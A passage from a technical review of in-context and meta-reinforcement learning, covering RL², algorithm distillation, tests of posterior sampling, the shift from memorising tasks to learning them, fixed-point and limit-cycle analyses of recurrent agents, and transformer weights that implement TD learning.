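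The match supports the inference less than it appears to. The best possible average in the bandit is 9.5, so every agent that solves it scores 9.5, whatever its mechanism. With only two tasks, an agent also has nothing to learn except which task it is in. The bandit does not even require a hidden state, because RL² receives its last action and reward as inputs, and the rule "repeat the action if it was rewarded, otherwise switch" is optimal. A similar rule, "keep going in the same direction and turn round at a dead end", solves the corridor as long as the last action still arrives as an input after the reset. An agent with an empty memory could therefore pass the test.

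Alver and Precup did not decode or change the hidden state, so their experiment establishes only that knowing the task is enough to perform this well. An agent that remembered much more than the task's identity could perform just as well. Mikulik and colleagues' networks seemed to keep distinctions that a Bayesian learner drops, and these had no visible effect on behaviour.

Alver and Precup also use their view to explain failures that other researchers had reported. An RL² agent that had learned to make a simulated ant walk forwards could not make it walk backwards, which makes sense if walking backwards was never among the tasks it could recognise. RL² also does badly when rewards are rare, since the agent cannot update its belief about the task without evidence. Their view also fits the planning-like choices in the two-step task, because computing an accurate belief requires a model of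 the transitions. But they collected these cases after the fact, and some have other explanations, since a learning algorithm would also do badly without rewards.

### Imitating a learner

Algorithm distillation comes with the opposite claim. Laskin and colleagues say that their transformer acquires a reinforcement-learning algorithm by imitating one. Its training loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | history up to t, current observation)

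where n runs over the training tasks, t runs over the steps of the learning history saved for each task, and aₜ is the action the source agent took. Laskin and colleagues call the step from the policy in the context to a slightly better one a policy improvement operator. They report that the resulting learner needs less data on a new task than the algorithm it imitates.

"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" uses environments in which the agent cannot identify the task from its observations. In Dark Room, the agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps per episode. It observes its own coordinates but not the goal, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal. In a variant, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. In the Watermaze, the agent uses camera images to navigate to a hidden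 platform that can be anywhere on a continuous floor.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes some readers' view that the results are strong evidence of a learned optimizer. Dark Room has only 81 tasks, one per cell, which differ only in the position of the goal. A single success reveals that position. The author suspects that the transformer learned a heuristic: if the context contains a rewarded episode, go to where it ended, and otherwise wander. (An episode in the basic Dark Room can contain several rewards, so "go to where the last reward came" fits better.) The author suspects that the transformer also imitates the level of skill in its context, so it plays more clumsily when the context looks like the early stages of training.

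Transformers trained only on expert play did not improve in this way. The post attributes this to their training data. Experts reach the goal in every episode, so the data contain no failures from which a network could learn to respond to a missing reward. The network probably picks some goal position from its training data and keeps going there. The difference might suggest that the learning histories taught something deeper, but the post's explanation is simpler. Transfer to a different kind of task would persuade the author of deeper learning, for example if a transformer trained on Dark Room learned in context to collect keys and open boxes.

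In the replies, one reader objected that the Watermaze seemed reasonably large. The author estimated from the published graphs that the context there held only one or two episodes. The reader concluded that thousands of steps pass through the context, and that a successful transformer relies on its memory of one or two good episodes. The reader also wondered why a network trained on whole learning histories is so poor at imitating the parts where the agent performs badly, and guessed that copying a successful run is such an easy rule that it dominates. Another reply allowed that some distillation of the algorithm might also be happening.

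The proposed heuristic resembles a very small learning algorithm that uses one fact from the context. It isn't recognition in Alver and Precup's sense, because it needs no stored list of goals. It would work for a position that never came up in training, including any point on the Watermaze's continuous floor. Noisy rewards would help to distinguish it from a fuller algorithm, since the heuristic follows the latest reward while a good learner weighs many. The ten-armed bandit is the closest to such a test, because it resembles Duan and colleagues' bandits, whose arms give random rewards. The transformer did well on it, but Laskin and colleagues report its scores there, not the rule it followed.

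### Is it posterior sampling?

Posterior sampling is a precise way to act on a belief about the task. The agent draws one possible task from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that task were the true one. In bandits this is called Thompson sampling. If the agent's posterior gives the left arm a 70% chance of being the best, the agent pulls it with 70% probability.

A network can do Thompson sampling without explicitly drawing a hypothesis about the task. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the best action from a record of earlier interactions. In a bandit task, the loss is lowest when the predictions match the posterior probability that each arm is the best one. Choosing an arm at random according to those probabilities is Thompson sampling. The argument assumes unlimited training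 data and a network that can represent the solution.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks live up to it. They count a transformer as a posterior sampler if its action probabilities have the form

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where D is the history, θ stands for the unknown properties of the task, p(θ | D) is the posterior, and K is a fixed way of choosing actions once θ is known. The definition concerns behaviour only, so the network need not represent a posterior anywhere. It has two consequences that Chen and colleagues could check.

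One requirement is that histories with the same sufficient statistic, here each arm's number of pulls and total reward, lead to the same action probabilities. Chen and colleagues altered histories without changing this statistic, either by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with random numbers that have the same average.

The other is the martingale property, which requires that an agent's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. With a flat prior, for example, one pull moves an arm's expected payoff from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, and the average is still 1/2. To test the property, the researchers let a network continue a trial by generating its own actions and rewards, and compared its action probabilities before and after.

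They tested four-layer transformers on bandits with win-or-nothing rewards, bandits with Gaussian rewards, and linear bandits, in which the payoffs of ten arms depend on two shared unknown numbers. Each test of the first property used 5,000 new bandits, and each test of the second used 5,000 continuations of a single history. Lee and colleagues' model, DPT, does not predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. The table shows how many tests rejected posterior sampling at the 5% level.

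| Model | What it learns to predict | Same-statistic tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | The best arm | 56 of 56 | Not possible |
| DPT′ | The best arm and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | The next pull and reward in Thompson-sampling histories | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Most rejections were very strong. The largest p-value for DPT was 0.00023, and many were below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The two exceptions for GDPT, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, came from win-or-nothing bandits. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the history could not affect them. Sorting the history then made no difference, but the networks still failed all the other tests, so sensitivity to order is not the main cause of the failures.

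These p-values measure how certain it is that a difference exists, and with 5,000 samples even a small difference becomes certain. The altered histories were also unusual. In the Gaussian bandits, rewards normally have a standard deviation of 0.3 around an arm's average, but the replacement rewards had one of nearly 0.6. A Bayesian learner that knows the true standard deviation would ignore the extra spread, but a network that approximates Bayes' rule only on ordinary histories might not.

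The martingale result for DPT′ should count for even less, because even a perfect version of this model could fail the test. Suppose the left arm always pays 0.5 and the right arm always pays either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The right arm is then the best with probability 0.5. Whenever DPT′ predicts "right", the accompanying reward is 1, because the right arm is best only if it pays 1. Adding this pull to the history makes it certain that the right arm is best, while adding a left pull changes nothing. The average later probability that the right arm is best is therefore 0.75 instead of 0.5, although the model has made no error in reasoning. GDPT avoids this problem because it predicts ordinary rewards, so its failures are better evidence.

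In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT lost almost exactly as much reward as Thompson sampling, even though it failed the tests, so good performance does not prove that an agent is doing posterior sampling. Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks behave almost exactly like Bayesian learners. Their finding is compatible with these failures, because they measured how large the differences were, while Chen and colleagues tested whether there were any. The failures also do not favour learning over recognition, because an agent that estimated every arm's payoff by exact Bayesian updating and then sampled from the resulting posterior would pass both tests.

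### From memorising to learning

An agent trained on a narrow enough set of tasks has nothing to learn within each task. Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), gives the example of a recurrent network trained on bandits whose first arm gives much more reward than the second. Training would lead such a network to choose the first arm whatever rewards it received, which is optimal on the training tasks but useless on others.

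Kirsch measured the effect of task variety in image classification, where he could produce as many tasks as he liked. He scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with a random linear transformation and shuffled the ten labels. Each combination of transformation and shuffle was a separate task. After each labelled example from a task, a transformer had to classify the next image. Kirsch measured learning by subtracting the transformer's accuracy on the first image from its accuracy on the last.

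With few training tasks, this difference was about zero. The network had memorised the tasks, and further examples did not help. With more tasks, it improved within the sequence, but only on tasks it had trained on, so it was using the examples to identify the task. With 8,192 (2¹³) or more tasks, large enough networks also improved on tasks they had not trained on. After training on scrambled digits and seeing 99 examples of a new task, the transformer classified the next image correctly 74% of the time for digits and 62% for pictures of clothing, compared with 10% by chance. Its training had not included pictures of clothing.

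A network's memory size was a better predictor of its ability to learn new tasks than its number of weights. Kirsch compared several architectures and found that those with similar memory sizes performed similarly, even though their weight counts differed widely. This fits the distinction between recognising and learning. A network needs 13 bits of memory to identify one of 8,192 known tasks, because its weights contain everything else, but it has to hold what it learns about a new task in its activations.

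Task variety is not always enough. When there were very many tasks, the loss hardly fell for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. Larger batches shortened this plateau. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch used the same label order in part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar transition in a setting small enough to trace the mechanism. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from K different ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The transformer can do this by counting how often each state follows another within the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also work out which of the K training chains produced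 the sequence and use probabilities stored in its weights, which requires less data but fails on new chains.

Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, networks learned the general method first, then replaced it with memorised chains if training continued long enough. Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last above 7,000 chains, because the network cannot store that many. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how long the general method survived with fewer chains. The lower threshold depends on which of the two mechanisms develops first during training. Slowing the general one roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the chain's identity raised it tenfold.

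The number of tasks at which networks begin to learn in context therefore varies, and the figures of 94 and 8,192 can't tell us what a transformer does with the 81 tasks of Dark Room. Both sets of experiments also involve prediction without actions or rewards. An agent's actions affect what evidence it gets, and it may never gather enough to identify its task.

### Telling the regimes apart from inside

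Gibson and colleagues distinguish four regimes, because a network can use either single states or pairs of neighbouring states as evidence. They measured how strongly the first attention layer attends to the previous state, how strongly the second attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and how many positions each layer attends to.

| Regime | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Basis of the prediction |
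|---|---|---|---|
| General, single states | Spread over the sequence | Little used | How often each state has occurred |
| Memorised, single states | Spread over the sequence | Little used | A stored chain with similar frequencies |
| General, pairs | Previous state | States that followed the current one before | What usually came next |
| Memorised, pairs | Previous state | Spread over the sequence | A stored chain with similar transitions |

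All of these measurements come from activations, since attention weights depend on the input. They distinguish the two regimes that use pairs from each other, but not the two that use single states. To distinguish those, the researchers had to replace the signal on each connection between components with its average, one connection at a time, and record how the prediction changed. The prediction depended on the current state in the memorised regime, but hardly at all in the general one.

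In the memorised regime with pairs, the second attention layer averages information about all the neighbouring pairs into one vector, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. When they took this vector from a chain B sequence and inserted it while the network processed a chain A sequence, the network predicted according to chain B. Linear probes indicated that the vector represents how probable each stored chain is, not the transition probabilities. Alver and Precup's experiment lacks this kind of evidence for recognition, which combines a decoded belief about the task with an intervention that changes the behaviour accordingly.

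However, a network can have a task vector without having memorised its tasks. In a stripped-down model with no mechanism for matching states, the same averaging circuit learned to generalise to new chains, given enough training chains and a vector large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. The attention pattern alone would not distinguish memorisation from generalisation, so one has to determine what the vector encodes or test the network on new chains.

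These findings relied less on the weights. For the general method, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer with eight adjustable numbers plus a set of preferences for positions in the sequence. Two weights dominated its training. One makes the first layer attend to the previous state, and the other makes the second layer look for matches with the current state, so the whole method can be read from the parameters. In the memorised regime, the chains must be stored in the weights, but the researchers inferred this from the network's predictions and the transplanted task vectors. They did not extract any chains from the parameters.

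Kirsch built a reinforcement-learning agent in which the arrangement of the weights alone rules out one form of memorising. The agent consists of many small recurrent networks that all share the same weights, so swapping two arms of a bandit only swaps their roles in the computation. Its weights therefore cannot store that the first arm is usually better, and this follows from the design without any test on data. On two-armed bandits it did about as well as an ordinary recurrent agent. The guarantee depends on a symmetry that Kirsch built in before training, which an ordinary RL² network lacks.

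## Recurrent agents studied as dynamical systems

A recurrent network with frozen weights applies the same update at every time step,

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ)

where h is the hidden state, x is the input, and the weights determine F. Mathematicians call this a discrete dynamical system and describe it by where its state goes in the long run, for example to a resting point or round a loop. If an agent learns in its hidden state, F contains its learning rule.

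### Fixed points and Jacobians

An agent's input changes as it acts, so researchers usually hold the input constant and work out where the hidden state would settle. A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged, so F(h*, x) = h*. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the standard way of finding such points to Sussillo and Barak. A computer starts from some hidden state and adjusts it until

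q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

is as small as possible. At a fixed point, q is zero. States where q is merely tiny matter too, because the network lingers there. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) counts any state with q below 10⁻⁸ as an approximate fixed point.

The Jacobian, J, describes how a small change in the hidden state grows or fades in one step. It is a matrix of derivatives, one for the effect of each unit's current value on each unit's next value. For a small displacement δ from a fixed point,

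F(h* + δ, x) ≈ h* + Jδ

Each eigenvalue of J is the factor by which a displacement in a particular direction is multiplied at each step. If the eigenvalue's magnitude is below one, the displacement gradually decays. If it is above one, the displacement grows and drives the network towards some other state. If it is near one, the displacement persists, so it can serve as a memory.

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) uses the Hartman–Grobman theorem to justify approximating a recurrent network as linear near its fixed points. A nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point if no eigenvalue there has magnitude exactly one. The theorem doesn't cover networks that store a continuous quantity without loss, because this requires an eigenvalue of exactly one.

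The one-unit toy agent follows h ← 0.9h + 0.1u. If u stays fixed, h settles at u, because 0.9u + 0.1u = u. Repeated rewarded left pulls would move h toward 1, rewarded right pulls toward −1, and unrewarded pulls toward 0. The Jacobian is 0.9, so a displacement shrinks to 37% of its size after −1/ln 0.9, or about 9.5, steps. A reward from ten pulls ago therefore affects h about a third as much as one from the latest pull.

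The toy agent is unusual because its Jacobian is the same everywhere. In a unit that follows h ← tanh(1.5h), the Jacobian depends on the current activation, even though the weight is always 1.5. This unit has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.86. At 0 the Jacobian is 1.5, so any small disturbance grows until the unit settles near 0.86 or −0.86. There the Jacobian is about 0.39, so the unit returns after small disturbances and can store one yes-or-no fact indefinitely. The analysis therefore needs both the weights, which determine the formula for the Jacobian, and the activations, which determine where to evaluate it.

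*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* also reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. If this held for meta-RL agents, it would help answer whether separately trained networks learn the same mechanism, which Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test left open. However, the tasks the paper lists are storing bits, generating sine waves and making context-dependent decisions, none of which requires learning a new task from rewards.

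### What the units of a frozen network encode

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) applied their earlier meta-RL work to neuroscience in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They propose that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a fast learner itself. In most of their simulations, an LSTM with 48 units represents this region. It chooses actions and also outputs a value, its estimate of the discounted future reward. The researchers froze its weights and compared it with humans and animals on the same tasks.

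In one task, modelled on an experiment with monkeys, each arm became more likely to give a reward the longer the agent went without choosing it. Wang and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between each unit's activation and the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the value of the left arm. A partial correlation removes the influence of the other factors. Each of these quantities was encoded by some of the units, and also by neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Units throughout the network encoded the upcoming action, usually more strongly than the other quantities.

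The last action and reward are inputs, so the reservoir effect would spread them through an untrained network as well. Value in this task depends on recent choices and rewards, so an untrained network might also carry some information about it. Wang and colleagues compared the units with monkey neurons but not with an untrained network, so these correlations don't show what training added.

In a second task, payoffs were stable for half of each 200-step test episode and kept switching in the other half. About 37% of the units tracked whether payoffs were currently stable or volatile, even after the researchers controlled for the previous reward, the next action and the current payoff probability. They calculated this figure within episodes, so it may include units that simply drifted from the first half to the second. They also compared different episodes at the same time step, which avoids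 this problem because some episodes began with the stable half and others with the volatile one. On held-out episodes, a separate linear decoder estimated an exact Bayesian learner's current belief about volatility from the hidden state.

The clearest evidence of a belief about the task comes from a third experiment, in which only one of two cues led to a reward, until the cues swapped roles. Wang and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the hidden state in 1,200 test episodes. At the start of each attempt, the states formed two clusters, depending on which cue was currently rewarded. After a swap, the state moved to the other cluster as soon as one outcome revealed the change.

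The researchers also calculated the network's reward prediction errors, which are the temporal-difference errors

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and V the network's value output. When the network had experienced the swap with one cue, its prediction error for the other cue changed immediately, although it had not yet seen that cue's new outcome. Monkeys' dopamine neurons show the same effect.

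On the two-step task, Wang and colleagues compared these errors with those of two hand-written learners, one that plans with a model of the task and one that has no model. The errors of the learner with a model accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors. The other learner's errors explained no additional variance once the researchers had removed what the two learners had in common. The comparison used 30 episodes from one of eight trained networks.

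The high correlation does not show that the network uses temporal-difference errors to learn within an episode. Wang and colleagues calculated the errors from the value output, which the outer loop had trained the network to produce. In the ordinary agent, nothing feeds these errors back into the frozen network. They also built a variant with separate networks for value and action, in which the action network receives the temporal-difference error instead of the reward. By raising or lowering this input after particular outcomes, they changed which arm the agent preferred while its weights stayed frozen. The error therefore drives learning in the variant, but only because the researchers supplied it as an input.

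### A learning rule in one picture

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual animals and humans in reward-learning tasks. The networks are so small that their whole update rule fits in a diagram. They are models of a learner, unlike meta-RL agents, which are trained to earn more reward. Networks with only one to four units predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than over 30 established models.

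Most of their networks are GRUs, whose next hidden state depends only on the current hidden state and input. In a task with two actions and win-or-nothing rewards, a one-unit network has four possible inputs, so four curves describe its rule completely. Ji-An and colleagues express the current preference as

L = log(P(left) / P(right))

and plot the change in L after each input against L itself. The result is called a phase portrait. A curve that crosses zero marks a fixed point, and the Jacobian there is one plus the curve's slope. For the toy agent, with h in place of L, the change is 0.1(u − h). This gives three parallel lines that cross zero at h = 1, 0 and −1. Their slope of −0.1 gives the familiar Jacobian of 0.9.

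Phase portraits can distinguish learning rules that often make the same choices. A model-free learner updates the values of its actions directly from rewards. If it repeatedly chooses left and gets no reward, its preference settles at indifference between the two sides. A Bayesian learner that knows that exactly one side is good treats a failure on the left as evidence for the right, so its preference settles on the right.

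The one-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices moved towards indifference after unrewarded choices, like a model-free learner. Its curves were also bent, so the effective learning rate depended on the strength of the monkey's existing preference. With two units, the diagram becomes a field of arrows showing where each pair of values goes next. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action drifted towards that of the other action instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues tested this interpretation by adding the drift to an ordinary model-free learner, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network.

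They also trained a larger network by meta-RL on a version of the two-step task and drew its phase portrait. The portrait resembled that of a Bayesian learner whose only variable is the probability that the first of the two second-stage states is currently the better one. It did not resemble the portraits of their model-based learners, which estimate each state's value from its rewards and combine those values with the known transition probabilities.

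This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who described their network's errors as model-based. But their planning learner used Bayes' rule to track which second-stage state was currently the good one, then calculated expected rewards from that belief, rather than estimating each state's value separately. That would make it close to what Ji-An and colleagues call a Bayesian learner, so the two results may describe much the same behaviour.

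The trained agent matched the Bayesian learner only approximately. The current preference and the latest input determine the next change in an exact one-variable learner, but in the trained agent they led to a range of changes, which appeared as several parallel lines in the phase portrait. Ji-An and colleagues call this a history effect, because traces of earlier inputs distort the update. Mikulik and colleagues had suspected that their networks kept such unnecessary distinctions between input histories, and here they visibly affect the agent's preferences.

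The parallel lines also show the diagram's limits. It contains the whole rule for a one-unit network, but in larger networks different hidden states can have the same L, because L reduces the state to a single number. To analyse networks with more than two units, Ji-An and colleagues fit a linear formula that predicts the one-step change from the current state. This resembles averaging the Jacobian over the states visited, so it can miss a learning rate that varies from state to state. The best networks for human choices had 5 to 20 units, too many to draw completely, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may not scale to more complex tasks.

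### Closed loops in mazes and games

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents in environments with much longer sequences of actions. One was a set of 10 × 10 mazes in which each cell had a 30% chance of being blocked and the agent saw only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. The others were games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The agents used simple recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba (a newer recurrent design). The researchers trained them either by reinforcement learning or by an evolutionary method that keeps useful random changes to the weights.

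Each trial followed the RL² scheme, with several episodes on the same maze or level. In the mazes, the network's only input was its view of the surrounding cells. It received neither its last action nor a reward, so the jump back to the start was its only sign of success. The maze agent adapts through its memory, but without those inputs it isn't an RL² agent in the full sense.

Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced a closed loop once per episode. The loop's shape depended on the maze or level. A loop can look closed in a two-dimensional plot without being closed in the full state, so Li and colleagues also measured the gap between the start and end in all dimensions and found it was about 10⁻⁵.

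They argue that these loops are limit cycles, which are closed paths that attract nearby states. To test this, they ran pairs of almost identical copies for 1,000 steps and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the distance between them changed at each step. A negative average means that the copies converge. The toy agent would score ln 0.9, or about −0.105. Trained agents mostly scored below zero, while randomly initialised networks scored above it. They also added random noise to the hidden state during an episode. In the mazes and most of the games, the state soon returned to its loop. It took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent must keep reacting to moving enemies or fish.

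In a GRU maze agent, Li and colleagues also calculated the Jacobian at each of 50 steps round a loop. They ignored the external input and treated the network as if it changed continuously, which makes stability a matter of whether the real parts of the eigenvalues are negative. All of them were. But the network actually moves in discrete steps, and its changing inputs affect its Jacobian. A displacement that reversed its sign and grew by half at every step would pass the continuous test and still be unstable. Stability at every point also doesn't guarantee stability over a whole loop, because the effects of successive Jacobians multiply. The matrices

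A = [0 2; 0 0] and B = [0 0; 2 0]

have only zero eigenvalues, yet applying B and then A quadruples a displacement in the first direction. The paired runs are better evidence because they measure the combined effect directly.

Even a genuine limit cycle isn't necessarily a sign of learning. If a network's memory fades and its inputs repeat, its hidden state will repeat too. When the toy agent repeatedly pulls left and is rewarded every other time, h ends up alternating between about 0.53 and 0.47 from any starting value. An untrained network with weak enough recurrent connections would also settle into a cycle if its inputs repeated. The random networks in the comparison had diverging states, so they don't rule out this explanation.

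To address this objection, Li and colleagues started a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly gave it the observations from one successful route. Many of the states settled into loops in which the network chose the wrong actions. In the real maze, those actions would have led to different observations and broken the loop. Only a few small clusters of states produced the actions that generate the observations from the route. Because identical inputs led to different loops, the network's current loop can also preserve information about its past.

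The loops of similar routes lay close together. Li and colleagues converted each route into a heat map and compared the heat maps with the centres of the loops, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two datasets that correlate most strongly. Across 20,000 tasks per setting, the ten strongest correlations all exceeded 0.7. In a control that used random hidden states, adjusted only to produce the right actions, correlations fell sharply after the third. An untrained recurrent network given the same observations would have been a better control, because its states would also reflect the route.

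In their most convincing experiment, they took the GRU maze agent's hidden state after it had settled into a loop and inserted it at the start of an episode, either whole or with some directions replaced by random values. The table gives the most common number of steps before the agent settled on its route.

| Hidden state at the start | Steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 |
| Whole state from a settled loop | About 50 |
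| Directions that best match the route kept, the rest random | About 50 |
| Directions that best match the route random, the rest kept | About 250 |

The agent therefore uses the information in those directions to follow a route without searching for it again. This shows that a decodable quantity also controls behaviour, which Allchin often failed to establish when probing reward-trained agents. The experiment doesn't show how the agent found the route. Li and colleagues analysed loops that form after the agent has adapted. They leave for future work the path from the initial hidden state to the loop, where any in-context learning algorithm would operate. They also studied only tasks with repeated episodes, and suggest that agents in continuous tasks might settle at fixed points or behave chaotically instead.

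### Inputs outside the picture

Searches for fixed points usually begin at states the network has visited. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) does this so that the points found are relevant to the network's task, and it also holds the input at zero. Both choices make the analysis manageable but leave out states that only an unusual input would produce.

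Analysing an agent's dynamics on its ordinary task can miss how it would respond to other inputs. Suppose the toy agent's unit followed h ← 0.9h + 0.1u³ instead of h ← 0.9h + 0.1u. For inputs of −1, 0 and 1, the two rules give identical hidden states, fixed points and phase portraits, and the Jacobian with respect to h is 0.9 in both. Recordings of the ordinary task therefore could not distinguish the two agents, however many trials they covered. But an input of 2, perhaps from an unusually large reward, would take the original unit towards 2 and the variant towards 8. In a network this small, the difference is clear from the update formula. In a large network, the weights also determine the response to every input, but a researcher would still have to find the input that matters.

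## Reading a reinforcement-learning algorithm from transformer weights

For one family of small transformers, researchers have read an entire learning rule from the weights. These networks do not choose actions. They perform policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward will follow from each state while the agent keeps to a fixed policy. The actions then drop out of the problem, leaving states that follow one another with certain probabilities and pay certain rewards. The value of a state s is the expected discounted reward from there on:

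v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s]

For each new environment, the frozen network receives a record of states and rewards as its context, along with a query state whose value it must estimate.

### The TD update

TD learning is a textbook algorithm for this problem. It describes each state by a vector of d features, φ(s), and estimates the state's value as w·φ(s), where w is a vector of adjustable numbers. After a transition from s to s′ with reward R, it computes the TD error, δ, and adjusts w:

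δ = R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)

w ← w + αδφ(s)

The step size α determines how far w moves. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds the current estimate, δ is positive and the estimate for s rises. Estimates for states with similar features rise too. The batch version averages the change in w over all n transitions in the record, then repeats the process on the same record with the new w.

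TD relies on its own estimate of the next state's value. Monte Carlo methods instead wait for the rewards that follow and move the estimate towards their discounted sum. The residual gradient method uses the TD error but multiplies it by φ(s) − γφ(s′) instead of φ(s), so it adjusts the estimates for both s and s′. A network trained to predict values could use any of these methods or another method.

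### One layer, one TD step

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down weights that make a transformer run TD. (This Wang is not the first author of the DeepMind papers.) Their transformer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and works with the raw scores. Its input is a matrix Z with one column per transition and a final column for the query state:

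| Rows | Column for transition j | Query column |
|---|---|---|
| First d | φⱼ, the features of the state | φ_q, the features of the query state |
| Next d | γφⱼ₊₁, the discounted features of the next state | 0 |
| Last | Rⱼ₊₁, the reward | 0 |

Each layer computes

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

Here Q combines the query and key matrices and scores every pair of columns. P replaces the value matrix and determines what one column passes to another. M is a fixed mask that prevents the query column from passing anything on.

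In the constructed weights, P is zero except for a 1 in its bottom right corner, so the layers read and change only the last row of Z. Q is zero except for −I in its top left corner and I directly to the right, where I is the d × d identity matrix. The score is then φᵢ·(γφⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ) between transition i and transition j, and −φᵢ·φ_q between transition i and the query.

The last row shows how this becomes TD. Let yⱼ be its entry for transition j, which starts as the reward. Each layer adds (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ·(γφⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ) to it. If w stands for the sum of (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ over all the layers so far, then

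yⱼ = Rⱼ₊₁ + γ w·φⱼ₊₁ − w·φⱼ

which is the TD error of transition j. By the same reasoning, the last entry of the query column is −w·φ_q, the query state's estimated value with its sign reversed. The network's output flips the sign back.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that after l layers the output is exactly w_l·φ_q, where w₀ = 0 and

w_{l+1} = w_l + (1/n) Σⱼ (Rⱼ₊₁ + γ w_l·φⱼ₊₁ − w_l·φⱼ) φⱼ

Each layer performs one step of batch TD on the context. The vector w never appears in Z, which holds only the errors and the value determined by w. Replacing the two identity blocks with 2I would double the step size, and using other matrices would give other variants of TD.

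If Q also contained the blocks I and −I in the rows below, the same transformer would run residual gradient instead. Anyone who knows the input format can therefore tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether those blocks are zero.

### A two-state example

Suppose state S0 leads to S1 with reward 1, and S1 leads back to S0 with reward 0. The discount is 0.5, and the context contains each transition once. The features are (1, 0) for S0 and (0, 1) for S1, so each state has a nonzero inner product only with itself, and an error at one state changes only that state's value. Doubling the blocks in Q cancels the factor 1/n, since n is 2. The table shows the TD errors in the last row of Z and the value the network would output for each query state.

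| After layer | TD error, S0 to S1 | TD error, S1 to S0 | Value of S0 | Value of S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The true values satisfy v(S0) = 1 + 0.5 v(S1) and v(S1) = 0.5 v(S0), so they are 4/3 and 2/3. The first layer adds S0's reward to the estimate for S0. The second adds half of that reward to the estimate for S1, which leads to S0, and the third adds a quarter of it to the estimate for S0. The remaining error halves with every layer.

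The weights contain none of these numbers. The same P and Q would evaluate an environment with other rewards or more visits to each state, and the theorem covers every such context. A recording of the last row could suggest that it holds TD errors, but only for the contexts in the recording. Analyzing these weights establishes this for untested contexts too, which the dynamical analyses of recurrent agents could not do.

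### The same update with softmax attention

The linear-attention construction uses negative attention scores to subtract one value from another. Practical transformers can't do this because they use softmax attention, whose weights are always positive. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Beyond Linear Attention* by moving the subtraction into the value matrix.

Their input has d + 3 rows. The first d rows hold each state's features, x(s), and row d + 1 holds the reward. The last two rows start at zero and serve as memory. Row d + 2 stores the discounted value of the next state, and row d + 3 stores the value of the current state. The only nonzero row of the value matrix has the entries 1, 1 and −1 for the last three input rows, so each column passes on its TD error, which is the reward plus the discounted next value minus the current value. The combined query-key matrix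 compares only features, so the score between two states is the inner product of their features.

Every layer has two attention heads. The current-value head averages the TD errors, giving more weight to transitions that started in similar states, and adds the result to row d + 3. The target-value head computes the same averages, multiplies them by γ and moves them one column to the left into row d + 2. There they update the discounted value of the state that comes next. Xie, Chen and colleagues prove that each layer changes the value of a state s as follows:

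v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + Σₖ K(sₖ₋₁, s) δₖ

K(sₖ₋₁, s) = exp(x(s)·x(sₖ₋₁)) / Σₘ exp(x(s)·x(sₘ₋₁))

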